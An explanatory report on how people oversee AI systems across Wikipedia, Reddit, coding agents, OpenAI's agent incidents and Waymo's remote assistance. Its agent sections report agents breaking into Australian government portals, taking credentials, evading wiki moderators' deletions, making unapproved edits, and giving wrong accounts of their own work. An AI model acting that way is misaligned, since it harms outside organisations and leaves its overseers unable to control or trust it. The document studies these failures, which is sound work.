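The clean-up of AI text depends more on chance. The rules are public, but no editor has to check any particular page. Morgenstern and colleagues studied banners placed by 797 people, three of whom placed around 7,700, or 70 percent. If one of them lost interest, a large part of the work could stop. The change in how often editors give reasons could also reflect the habits of very few people.

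Editors disagree about what to do with the text once they find it. Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles because they contained invented content, and other volunteers canceled the proposals. Public disagreement can prevent hasty deletions, but it can also leave false claims online while people argue.

The number of banners shows the scale of the work, but not how many pages still need repair. Each page takes considerable time to fix. Wiki Education's paid staff spent far longer cleaning up articles than the organization thinks contributors had spent creating them. Editors were already "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI before the March ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

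Other language editions have fewer people to do this. Around 2018, English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators, German about 200 and Chinese about 75. German editors banned AI-generated articles in February 2026, and Ukrainian editors followed in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Chinese Wikipedia has its own clean-up project, but in October parts of it were still placeholders.

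Small editions without their own approval process for bots come under a global one, which is stricter than the English procedure. Even so, *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Much of this automated writing is older than chatbots, and an article built from census data can be accurate. But in the Egyptian Arabic edition, one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality. A volunteer working eight hours a day would need almost six years to spend one minute on each.

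## Reddit: volunteer moderators with little say over AI on their forums

Reddit also depends on volunteers, but a company owns the site, and the volunteers cannot refuse a new AI feature as Wikipedia's editors did. The site has more than 130 million daily visitors and over 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Each community, called a subreddit, has its own subject and volunteer moderators. Moderators can ban members' AI-generated posts, but not the AI-generated answers that Reddit adds to their subreddits' pages.

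### What moderators control

The person who creates a subreddit appoints its moderators. Moderators write the subreddit's rules, remove posts and comments, and ban people who break the rules. They can also program Automoderator, or Automod, a bot that checks every new post against instructions such as a list of forbidden words. Reddit's employees, known as admins, enforce a separate sitewide content policy. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, moderators carry out most community moderation without the company's involvement.

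Reddit has limited what moderators can do in a dispute with the company. In 2023, moderators made thousands of subreddits private or read-only to protest against higher charges for the API, which lets outside software use Reddit's data. Moderators can still stop working, but according to Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy*, they now need Reddit's permission to make a subreddit private.

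Moderators also know less than the company about the accounts they judge. In *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (2026), lyra, a moderator of several small subreddits, describes receiving notifications that accidentally showed Reddit's reasons for removing spam. The reasons included a spam score and the account's age, internet provider and email domain. Moderators normally saw only that "Auto" had removed the comment. In summer 2026, Reddit began showing them the reasons for more of its removals, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's announcements.

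### The rules on AI content

Reddit allows people to write posts with AI, but moderators may set stricter rules, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. To find out how many had done so, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024 for *AI Rules?* (2024). They refined a language model's instructions until its answers closely matched their own, then used it to pick out rules about AI.

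Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared both times, the number with an AI rule rose from 1,348 to 2,808, or from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Among the largest 1 percent of subreddits, the share rose from 8.4 to 17.1 percent. The overall share is low partly because fewer than a third of the subreddits had published any rules. Some moderators also use older rules, such as a ban on plagiarism, against AI text.

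Of the 4,458 AI rules in the 2024 data, 55 percent were outright bans, 24 percent banned AI content only in some circumstances, and 18 percent dealt with disclosing it. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative communities, gives examples of how much the rules vary. Some subreddits allow each user one AI-generated post a week. r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, and r/aiArt forbids members to question whether someone used AI to make an image.

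Moderators of one art subreddit could therefore remove a picture because AI made it, while another subreddit allows only AI-made pictures. Moderation is inconsistent across the site but not ad hoc, because each community has published its rule in advance and people can choose where to post.

### How moderators detect AI text

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators in summer 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). Together, the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. The study sought out communities that restricted AI content, so its findings show how moderators enforce such rules, not what Reddit's moderators think in general.

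Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for telltale words, phrases or structures. Six checked the user's account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four compared a post with the way people usually write in that subreddit, and four looked for factual errors. A moderator of r/museum, an art forum, would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of.

Six moderators also pasted posts into AI-detection software, but they did not trust it enough to rely on its results alone. One found that a detector flagged every poem. Moderators sometimes talked to the user or watched the account for a while before banning them, because they did not want to punish an innocent person. Checking posts is slow because a moderator has to read all of a long answer that someone can generate in seconds.

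Most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that those methods might be biased. Lloyd and colleagues consider this a problem because earlier research found that people cannot reliably tell AI text from human writing, and that they are more likely to suspect some social groups of using AI than others. For example, a subreddit could ban someone who speaks English as a second language because their formal writing sounds like a chatbot's.

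Seven moderators said that AI content had decreased after their subreddit adopted a rule, but people may only have become better at hiding it, as with Wiki Education's falling figures. One r/news moderator acknowledged that "there has to be a lot that we're missing." Chatbots have improved greatly since these interviews, so the moderators' confidence is harder to justify now.

Both interviewees from r/changemyview, a debating forum, had little concern about AI. One expected it to make trolling easier but thought trolls there were not hard to spot.

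### The r/changemyview experiment

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum to test whether AI could change people's minds. They posted AI-generated comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people, without telling the moderators or the forum's 3.8 million members.

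The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some claimed personal experience of the subject. The invented identities included a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

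Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The experiment had human oversight in a narrow sense. The reviewers could catch a badly written or offensive comment, but they were unlikely to object to deceiving the forum because they were part of the team doing it.

Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, meaning that it hid their posts without telling the account holder (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 remained. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, so it had probably treated the 21 accounts as ordinary spam.

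The moderators found out when the researchers emailed them. In the email, the researchers admitted that the experiment had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators told the forum's members on April 26, 2025.

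The detection methods that moderators had described in 2023 were poorly suited to these accounts. A sudden change in style can reveal that someone has started using a chatbot, but an account that has used one since its first comment shows no such change. The researchers also posted only about 14 comments a day, spread over many accounts.

The university had approved the study. After the announcement, it stood by that approval but issued a warning to the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical," and the company began making legal demands of the researchers, according to 404 Media's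 *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers defended their decision not to seek consent. Asking for it could have affected the results, because people may respond differently to a comment they know comes from AI. But the researchers could have asked the moderators before starting, and the moderators could have told members that a study was planned without identifying the accounts. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias support research of this general kind but call this experiment unethical.

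The moderators had to enforce the rule the researchers broke, yet nobody consulted them about the experiment. They also had no access to the account data Reddit uses to find suspicious users.

### Reddit Answers and the heroin advice

Later in 2025, moderators objected to AI content from Reddit itself. The company's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, answers questions using what people have posted. The mobile app had started showing links to "Related Answers" below ordinary discussions, including one on r/FamilyMedicine.

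One of these answers, about managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Kratom is a plant extract that the US Food and Drug Administration warns against because it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* quotes a healthcare worker who tested the tool and found that the first post it cited urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom.

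The same tester asked about medical uses of heroin. The tool described heroin's use as controversial and strictly regulated, but also quoted a Reddit user who credited the drug with saving their life, according to BroBible's *Yet Another Reason Not To Trust AI*. When asked about fever in newborn babies, the tool gave both accurate and potentially dangerous advice.

Moderators of r/FamilyMedicine could not remove an AI answer that repeated the heroin comment from elsewhere on Reddit, though they could have deleted the comment itself if someone had posted it in their forum. Several moderators of health forums complained that they could neither turn the feature off nor flag a wrong answer, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*.

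The examples come from a few people's tests, so they show that the tool could give dangerous advice but not how often it did. A way to flag answers would have helped Reddit find out how often this happened.

Reddit responded by no longer showing "Related Answers" on sensitive topics below posts. This sensible fix protected readers of every health forum, including those whose moderators had not noticed the problem. But Reddit did not reply when Engadget asked which topics it considered sensitive. Moderators of a forum about electrical repairs, where bad advice can also kill, would not know whether the change covered their forum.

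Lloyd and colleagues recommend that platforms let each community opt out of generative AI features. Reddit already offers this kind of choice for other features. When it introduced video comments in June 2026, it gave moderators settings to control who could post them, and time to choose before the feature opened to everyone. In its monthly updates from June to October 2026, Reddit announced tests of a search tab for AI answers and AI summaries of trending topics, but no setting to keep AI answers off a subreddit's pages.

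### The tools Reddit has added

Reddit has done more to help moderators with AI content from other people. On March 25, 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted automated accounts and checks that an account belongs to a human, according to PPC Land (2026). The checks apply only to accounts that behave suspiciously, for example by writing posts too quickly. Since September, Reddit has also excluded accounts from its recommendations if they have not completed a check it asked for.

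These measures target automated accounts, not AI-written text. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into Reddit could pass the check, so moderators who ban AI text still have to recognize it themselves.

AI content also became harder to find in June 2025, when Reddit began letting users hide their past posts and comments from their profiles. Moderators can still see them for 28 days, according to Dataconomy's *New Reddit setting lets users hide subreddit activity* (2025), but other members cannot. Seven of the moderators in the 2023 interviews shared the work of finding AI content with members, who now have less evidence.

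Reddit's new Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Automod can look for particular words, but it cannot detect rudeness that its programmer did not foresee. Moderators choose which rules the model enforces and whether it removes a post or sends it to them for review. They can preview its decisions on sample posts and read logs afterwards (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*).

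Rules Hub, unlike Reddit Answers, gives moderators real authority over an AI system. It may help less with bans on AI text, since understanding what a post means does not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it. Reddit tested Rules Hub with about 700 communities and opened it to newly created ones in August 2026. Reddit says the tool is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities (Android Authority, 2026). The largest subreddits are also the most likely to have AI rules.

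Scott reports in *Reddit mods* that moderators complained Rules Hub could enforce only two of eight rules. In September, Reddit released an improved version that covers more rules, and it has promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped test the replacement.

Moderators will also depend more on Reddit for tools they build themselves. The company plans to end the remaining public access to its API in March 2027 and is moving outside apps and bots to its own Developer Platform. One r/WritingPrompts moderator had tested a homemade bot that ran new posts through AI detectors. Such bots will have to run on Reddit's platform, under its terms.

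### Reddit's case for central control

Reddit can see how people create accounts and how those accounts behave across thousands of subreddits, but a moderator sees mainly one. When bots using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to stop them. Sharing all of Reddit's data with volunteers would expose users' personal details and could help spammers avoid detection.

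The company can also act faster than volunteers can. In July 2026, it reported that its software now takes less than five seconds, on average, to act on hateful or violent content after detecting it, down from hours. Reddit also argues that better central detection would help newcomers, because many moderators keep out spam by blocking accounts that are new or have little karma, the points users earn when others like their posts.

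Reddit's figures are hard to check because it publishes percentage changes without the starting numbers. It reported that actions against hate and violence had increased by more than 200 percent, while false positives had fallen by over 40 percent. Reddit does not specify whether the second figure refers to the error rate or the number of errors. If it is the rate, three times as many actions at 60 percent of the old rate would produce 1.8 times as many wrongful removals. If it is the number, there are fewer wrongful removals than before.

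The argument for central control is convincing for spam and violent threats, which almost every subreddit wants Reddit to stop. It is much weaker for AI answers shown below a community's own discussions, where moderators may know the subject better than Reddit does. Reddit could reasonably want its search tool to work the same way everywhere, but it could still let moderators report a dangerous answer to someone who can remove it.

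## AI agents: approval by users and later review of records

An AI agent can do harm directly because it runs commands, edits files and uses websites itself, whereas a dangerous answer from Reddit's search tool does harm only if a reader acts on it. The user who set the task can oversee the agent by approving its actions or checking the result, and the company that runs the agent can search its records later. Other people end up checking an agent's work without having agreed to, such as volunteers whose website it has written to.

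### Asking the user for permission

Many agents require the user's permission before certain steps, such as deleting a file, installing a program or opening a website. The user can allow the step, refuse it or, in many tools, allow all later steps of the same kind. Approval in advance matters most when nobody can undo the step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites an agent from the software company Replit that erased databases.

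Permission requests only work if the user reads them. Approval fatigue sets in when users have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading new ones. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day. A user who takes 20 seconds over each request spends about 33 minutes a day on them, while one who takes three seconds spends five. Three seconds is too short to work out what an unfamiliar command will do, but on most days nothing goes wrong for the faster user, so the habit forms easily.

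The share of requests that users approve would not show how carefully they review them. If two of 100 requests are harmful, a user who refuses only those two and a user who refuses only two harmless ones both approve 98 percent. Researchers could tell these users apart by planting harmful requests in a test and counting how many each user refuses. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers but did not log their approvals, so their study gives no approval rate. It does show that much of the work of overseeing an agent happens outside the approval step.

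### How 17 developers oversee their agents

The researchers interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. They sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight, and they acknowledge that their questions helped shape the categories.

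Some oversight happens before the agent receives a task. Developers write standing instructions about a project, restrict which code libraries the agent may use, or keep a "deny list" of things it must never delete. A deny list avoids approval fatigue because it works even when nobody is paying attention. But the developers used such controls very unevenly. One spent a lot of time configuring agents, while another admitted to using the default settings. A third worked with an agent another team had set up, and didn't know who had chosen the underlying model.

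Developers also ask the agent for a plan, question that plan and break large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer had learned not to "go completely hands-off" after agents made a technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere.

Developers in one study rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only skimmed it. Some took an unusually long run as a sign that something had gone wrong. Reading the reasoning more closely might not have helped much, since one developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were confidently worded but wrong about 10 percent of the time. Correcting an agent partway through often failed too, so others in the study sometimes stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

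Most of the discussion was about the fourth kind, reviewing the finished work. Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not written it and there was so much of it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When asked to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to read everything again.

### Four shortcuts

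Many of the developers coped with this by checking the agent's plan, which was easier than checking the code, and assuming that the work had followed the plan. That assumption is risky, and one participant said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent."

Many of the developers also treated code as correct if it passed its tests. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. This could work if a person checked that the tests covered everything the software had to do. But developers sometimes let the agent write the tests too, and an agent that misinterprets the task can make the same error in both the code and the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier research on fixes that passed their tests but did not work.

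A third shortcut was to skim summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd. The fourth was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, a form of automation bias. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

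The researchers at first disagreed about whether these practices were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They settled on "imperfect-yet-necessary," arguing that agents produce too much for anyone to check exhaustively. That explains why developers take shortcuts, but the interviews can't show how many faults go unnoticed as a result.

How closely developers checked code also depended on what it was for. One developer working on a large existing system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly what it did. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Both choices are reasonable, and a company could make them a rule, but developers in the study mostly decided for themselves how closely to look. Dhanorkar and colleagues call these "ad-hoc evolving practices."

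The developers were experienced and worked at well-funded companies, so less experienced users probably check less well. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it safer not to watch. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, and a user who returns after several hours has far more to review.

### How OpenAI found the June intrusions

Companies keep records of what their agents do and can search those records for problems that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI discovered through such a search that its agents had entered Australian government systems.

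TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on June 18, 2026, the agent was trying to work out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent ran commands there, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own behind.

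The agent had not yet been deployed to customers. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incidents happened "during internal training and evaluation," and the model in the Medicare case lacked the safety measures of the company's public products. But the agent had access to the live internet, so strangers were exposed to its mistakes just as they would be to a finished product's, with fewer safeguards to protect them.

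OpenAI did not notice the Australian cases for about two months. In July, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called this the most severe event so far. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible and announced it on July 21, according to Fortune (2026). The company conceded that it could have responded sooner, based on earlier signals. It then reviewed old training runs and found the Australian cases in mid-August.

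The table shows when OpenAI told the agencies. The first four rows are based on Stanciuc, and the last is based on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

| Agency or website | What the agents did in June | When OpenAI gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Broke in, ran commands, took files and credentials | September 10 |
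| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed key to download survey totals | September 10 |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used credentials embedded in a public crime map to retrieve settings and logs | September 18 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls; the downloads appear to have been public | September 24 |
| A New South Wales government website | Accessed non-public historical data on bushfires | About October 1 |

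OpenAI said the agents had taken no records about individual patients or crimes from the first four agencies.

OpenAI warned Services Australia about the breach 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly the first eight weeks, then knew for nearly four weeks before telling the agency. Searching records sooner would have shortened only the first delay. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, OpenAI sent the warning to a general email address. Anyone who had stolen the portal's credentials in the meantime, by the same route or another, would have had extra weeks to use them.

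OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company admitted it should have notified the government sooner. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, it acknowledged that its first responses "fell short," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the inquiry OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

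The New South Wales website case suggests that notification, at least, has become faster. OpenAI discovered the access on September 29 and told the state government after a 48-hour review. But the access had happened in June, so the government learned of it more than three months later.

### The American websites

The American cases were much less serious. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and with data from the Census Bureau. The information was public. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials, no changes to its systems and no sign of a compromise. On the evidence so far, this was not a break-in. By their account, OpenAI did not disclose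 when the activity took place or when it told the agencies.

Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing other federal and state websites, but it could not clearly attribute all of that activity to OpenAI.

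Transluce worked partly from data on the open web and did not need OpenAI's internal records. It shared details with OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the lab's report. Outsiders can therefore check some of a company's account of its agents, but only where the agents have left public traces.

### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI is still looking for other cases. The company said in a blog post, reported by the Guardian, that it had 50 petabytes of records to review. It is working back through them month by month. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is looking for cases where a model changed a website or used passwords, API access or other sensitive credentials.

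People could not read this much material. OpenAI calculated that one person reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need about 66 million years, assuming it were all plain English. The calculation is correct if each word takes up about six bytes. Even if software narrowed the records down to one part in a million, an illustrative figure, reading what remained would take about 280 people working full-time for a year.

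OpenAI uses AI to help sift the records and plans to add more computing power. The review costs over $500,000 a day. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, describes this as spending on the investigation, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report at one point ties it to the AI that sifts the records. If the figure covers only computing, staff costs are extra.

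People presumably judge the serious findings, as they do when software flags a ChatGPT conversation, and the 48 hours spent on the New South Wales case suggests more than an automatic notice. But Bot Mutiny does not report how many reviewers there are or what share of the flagged records they read, so the human review could be thorough or very thin.

The search also depends on what OpenAI tells the software to look for. Stolen passwords and altered websites are sensible priorities because they can do lasting damage. An agent that misled someone by email would leave a different kind of trace, which a search for stolen passwords could miss. OpenAI could get some idea of what the first search missed by running a second search for other kinds of harm, or by having people read a random sample of the records that the software cleared.

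By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about AI agent activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI says it prefers to notify an organization when an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, so the total is not a count of successful hacks. OpenAI expects to find more cases, some of them months old.

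### People who never agreed to oversee an agent

Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and help improve, may also have to review agents' work. They read the changes that contributors propose and decide whether to accept them. When an agent sends a change, they have to review it without having chosen the agent, written its instructions or seen its plan.

The developers in the Microsoft study found it hard to review code even from agents they had instructed themselves. A maintainer starts with less information and may have only a few free hours a week. In a hypothetical case where an agent needs five minutes to prepare a change and a maintainer needs 30 to check it, an agent running for 24 hours could produce 288 changes, which would take 18 people eight hours each to check. Maintainers could refuse to look at any changes from agents, but they might also turn away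 useful work from people.

Volunteers on a website can have even less protection, because a page may appear before anyone has reviewed it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing pages on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, and used it as a message board. The wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, according to another report in Fortune (2026). The agents found a way around the deletions and continued.

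The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who investigated took this as evidence that OpenAI's employees had learned what was happening and shut the agents down. The timing supports that explanation but does not prove it. If they were right, the moderators were removing pages one by one while the people who could shut the agents down worked at OpenAI.

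OpenAI did not tell the public about the wiki at the time. SiliconANGLE reports that the company handled the Hugging Face hack as a conventional security incident and disclosed it the next day, but regarded the wiki activity as another example of the misalignment, or undesired model behavior, that it had already documented in its research. OpenAI admitted that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that did not look like a security incident.

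That distinction is useful inside a company, where one team handles break-ins and another studies how models behave, but it matters little to a moderator, who has to delete the same pages either way. OpenAI classified the episode without a reporting standard, so this part of its oversight was ad hoc.

Wikipedia's editors may have encountered the same kind of agent. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wikimedia Foundation says that agents made unapproved edits to its wikis, and it believes OpenAI operated them. The agents also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. An unannounced agent, unlike an approved bot, has no known operator, so editors can block its account but may not know whom to ask to stop it.

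### What each group can see and stop

The three groups hold different pieces of information, and their powers differ as well.

| Group | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The task, the plan, permission requests and the result | A step before it happens, or the whole run |
| The company | Records from many runs, including ones nobody watched | An agent while it runs, if an alert reaches staff in time; otherwise only later runs |
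| Outsiders | What reaches their own website or project | One page, change or account at a time |

A permission request might have prevented the Medicare breach, because a person could easily have refused to let an agent run commands on a government portal to look up a spending figure. But people could not approve every step of the training runs and tests that generate these enormous records. Requiring approval only for rare and dangerous steps, such as using a password nobody gave the agent, would reduce the number of requests and make each one more likely to get proper attention.

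Live alerts are a compromise between approving every action and searching old records. The July alert let OpenAI identify its own agents within a day, compared with about two months for the Australian cases. But alerts bring back the problem of false alarms, and someone has to be available to respond. OpenAI has added safeguards since the Hugging Face hack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

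Outsiders sometimes know things that the company's records don't show. OpenAI can see that an agent downloaded a file, but the agency that owns the file knows whether it was meant to be public. The agency can also change a stolen password or repair the weakness that let the agent in. For this reason, Australia's government has told its departments to take stock of their old technology, but they can't look for damage from a particular break-in until someone discovers it and tells them.

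For now, OpenAI largely decides when that happens. It has promised to set up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due before the end of 2026 to propose better rules for reporting such incidents. A fixed reporting deadline, counted from when staff first found evidence of unauthorized access, would have helped Services Australia more than a faster search, at least during the four weeks when OpenAI already knew.

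## Waymo: remote staff who assist driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis, like AI agents, act without a person approving each step. But Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, keeps staff on duty day and night to respond to requests from the cars. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo has decided in advance who responds, what triggers a request and which responses are possible. Staff usually respond within seconds, but the system broke down in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco caused too many cars to send requests at once.

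### One request for help

When the situation on the road is ambiguous, the car's software can send a question to a remote assistant, a worker in an operations center who may be thousands of miles away. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), traffic cones are arranged unusually and the question is which lane they close. Each question goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.

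The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the footage. Depending on the question, the assistant may answer yes or no, tell the car to use a particular lane, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean.

The software keeps control of the driving. It checks each suggestion from remote staff against what is happening around the car, and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested path. Most of the time, the software resolves the problem before remote staff respond.

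In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office published replies from Waymo, Aurora (2026) and five other companies. Waymo described one exception to its rule against remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, specially trained staff can move it onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. At the time of its reply, Waymo had done this only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

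If a Waymo car loses its connection to the remote staff, it should find a safe place to pull over. If it stops and cannot continue, roadside staff collect it. Even when the connection works, the remote staff may be slow to answer, and a car at an unlit traffic light may wait for their reply.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant's answer can determine what a Waymo car does, although Waymo describes the role as *Advice, not control* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop signs were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle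 Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car had acted correctly until a person intervened. It is best at rejecting bad advice when a suggested path would hit something, because its sensors can detect the obstacle. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer when the software needs that answer to interpret what the sensors have detected.

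### How many cars each worker covers

Waymo disclosed in its letter to Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo keeps its actual ratio confidential, and it would differ from this one because some cars are always parked and some of the 70 deal mainly with collisions and other emergencies. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo would now need about 105 assistants on duty to keep the same ratio, and if it still had 70, each would cover about 64 cars.

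The number of rides is a better guide to the workload. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was then giving about 400,000 rides a week, which left less than two minutes of staff time per ride. The staff could not have watched every ride from start to finish, and Waymo says its assistants do not monitor cars continuously.

Whether two minutes is enough depends on how often the cars need an answer, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a trade secret and a poor measure of how well its software drives, since the software resolves most requests itself. But without some idea of how many requests there are, outsiders cannot judge whether Waymo has enough staff.

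About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only US staff handle the most complex emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

Recruits need a driver's license and five years of clean driving, and must pass a drug test. They practice on recordings of real events and take a certification test for each type of request. Waymo retrains them every six months, tests a random 45 percent of them for drugs and alcohol every three months, and immediately withdraws the certification of anyone who makes a mistake. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the program against an industry consortium's guidelines. The audit would have been more demanding if someone outside the industry had written the guidelines.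 OpenAI has not described a comparable outside audit of the people who review flagged chats.

Waymo says its remote assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the US centers, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office criticizes Waymo for this extra delay and for employing overseas staff without US driver's licenses. The extra tenth of a second matters little, because the exchange lasts several seconds and the software drives the car throughout. The lack of a license is a more serious concern, since an assistant may have to apply American traffic rules. Waymo says it trains overseas staff in local road rules, and the assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, not overseas.

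### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number. Assistants took longer to respond, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

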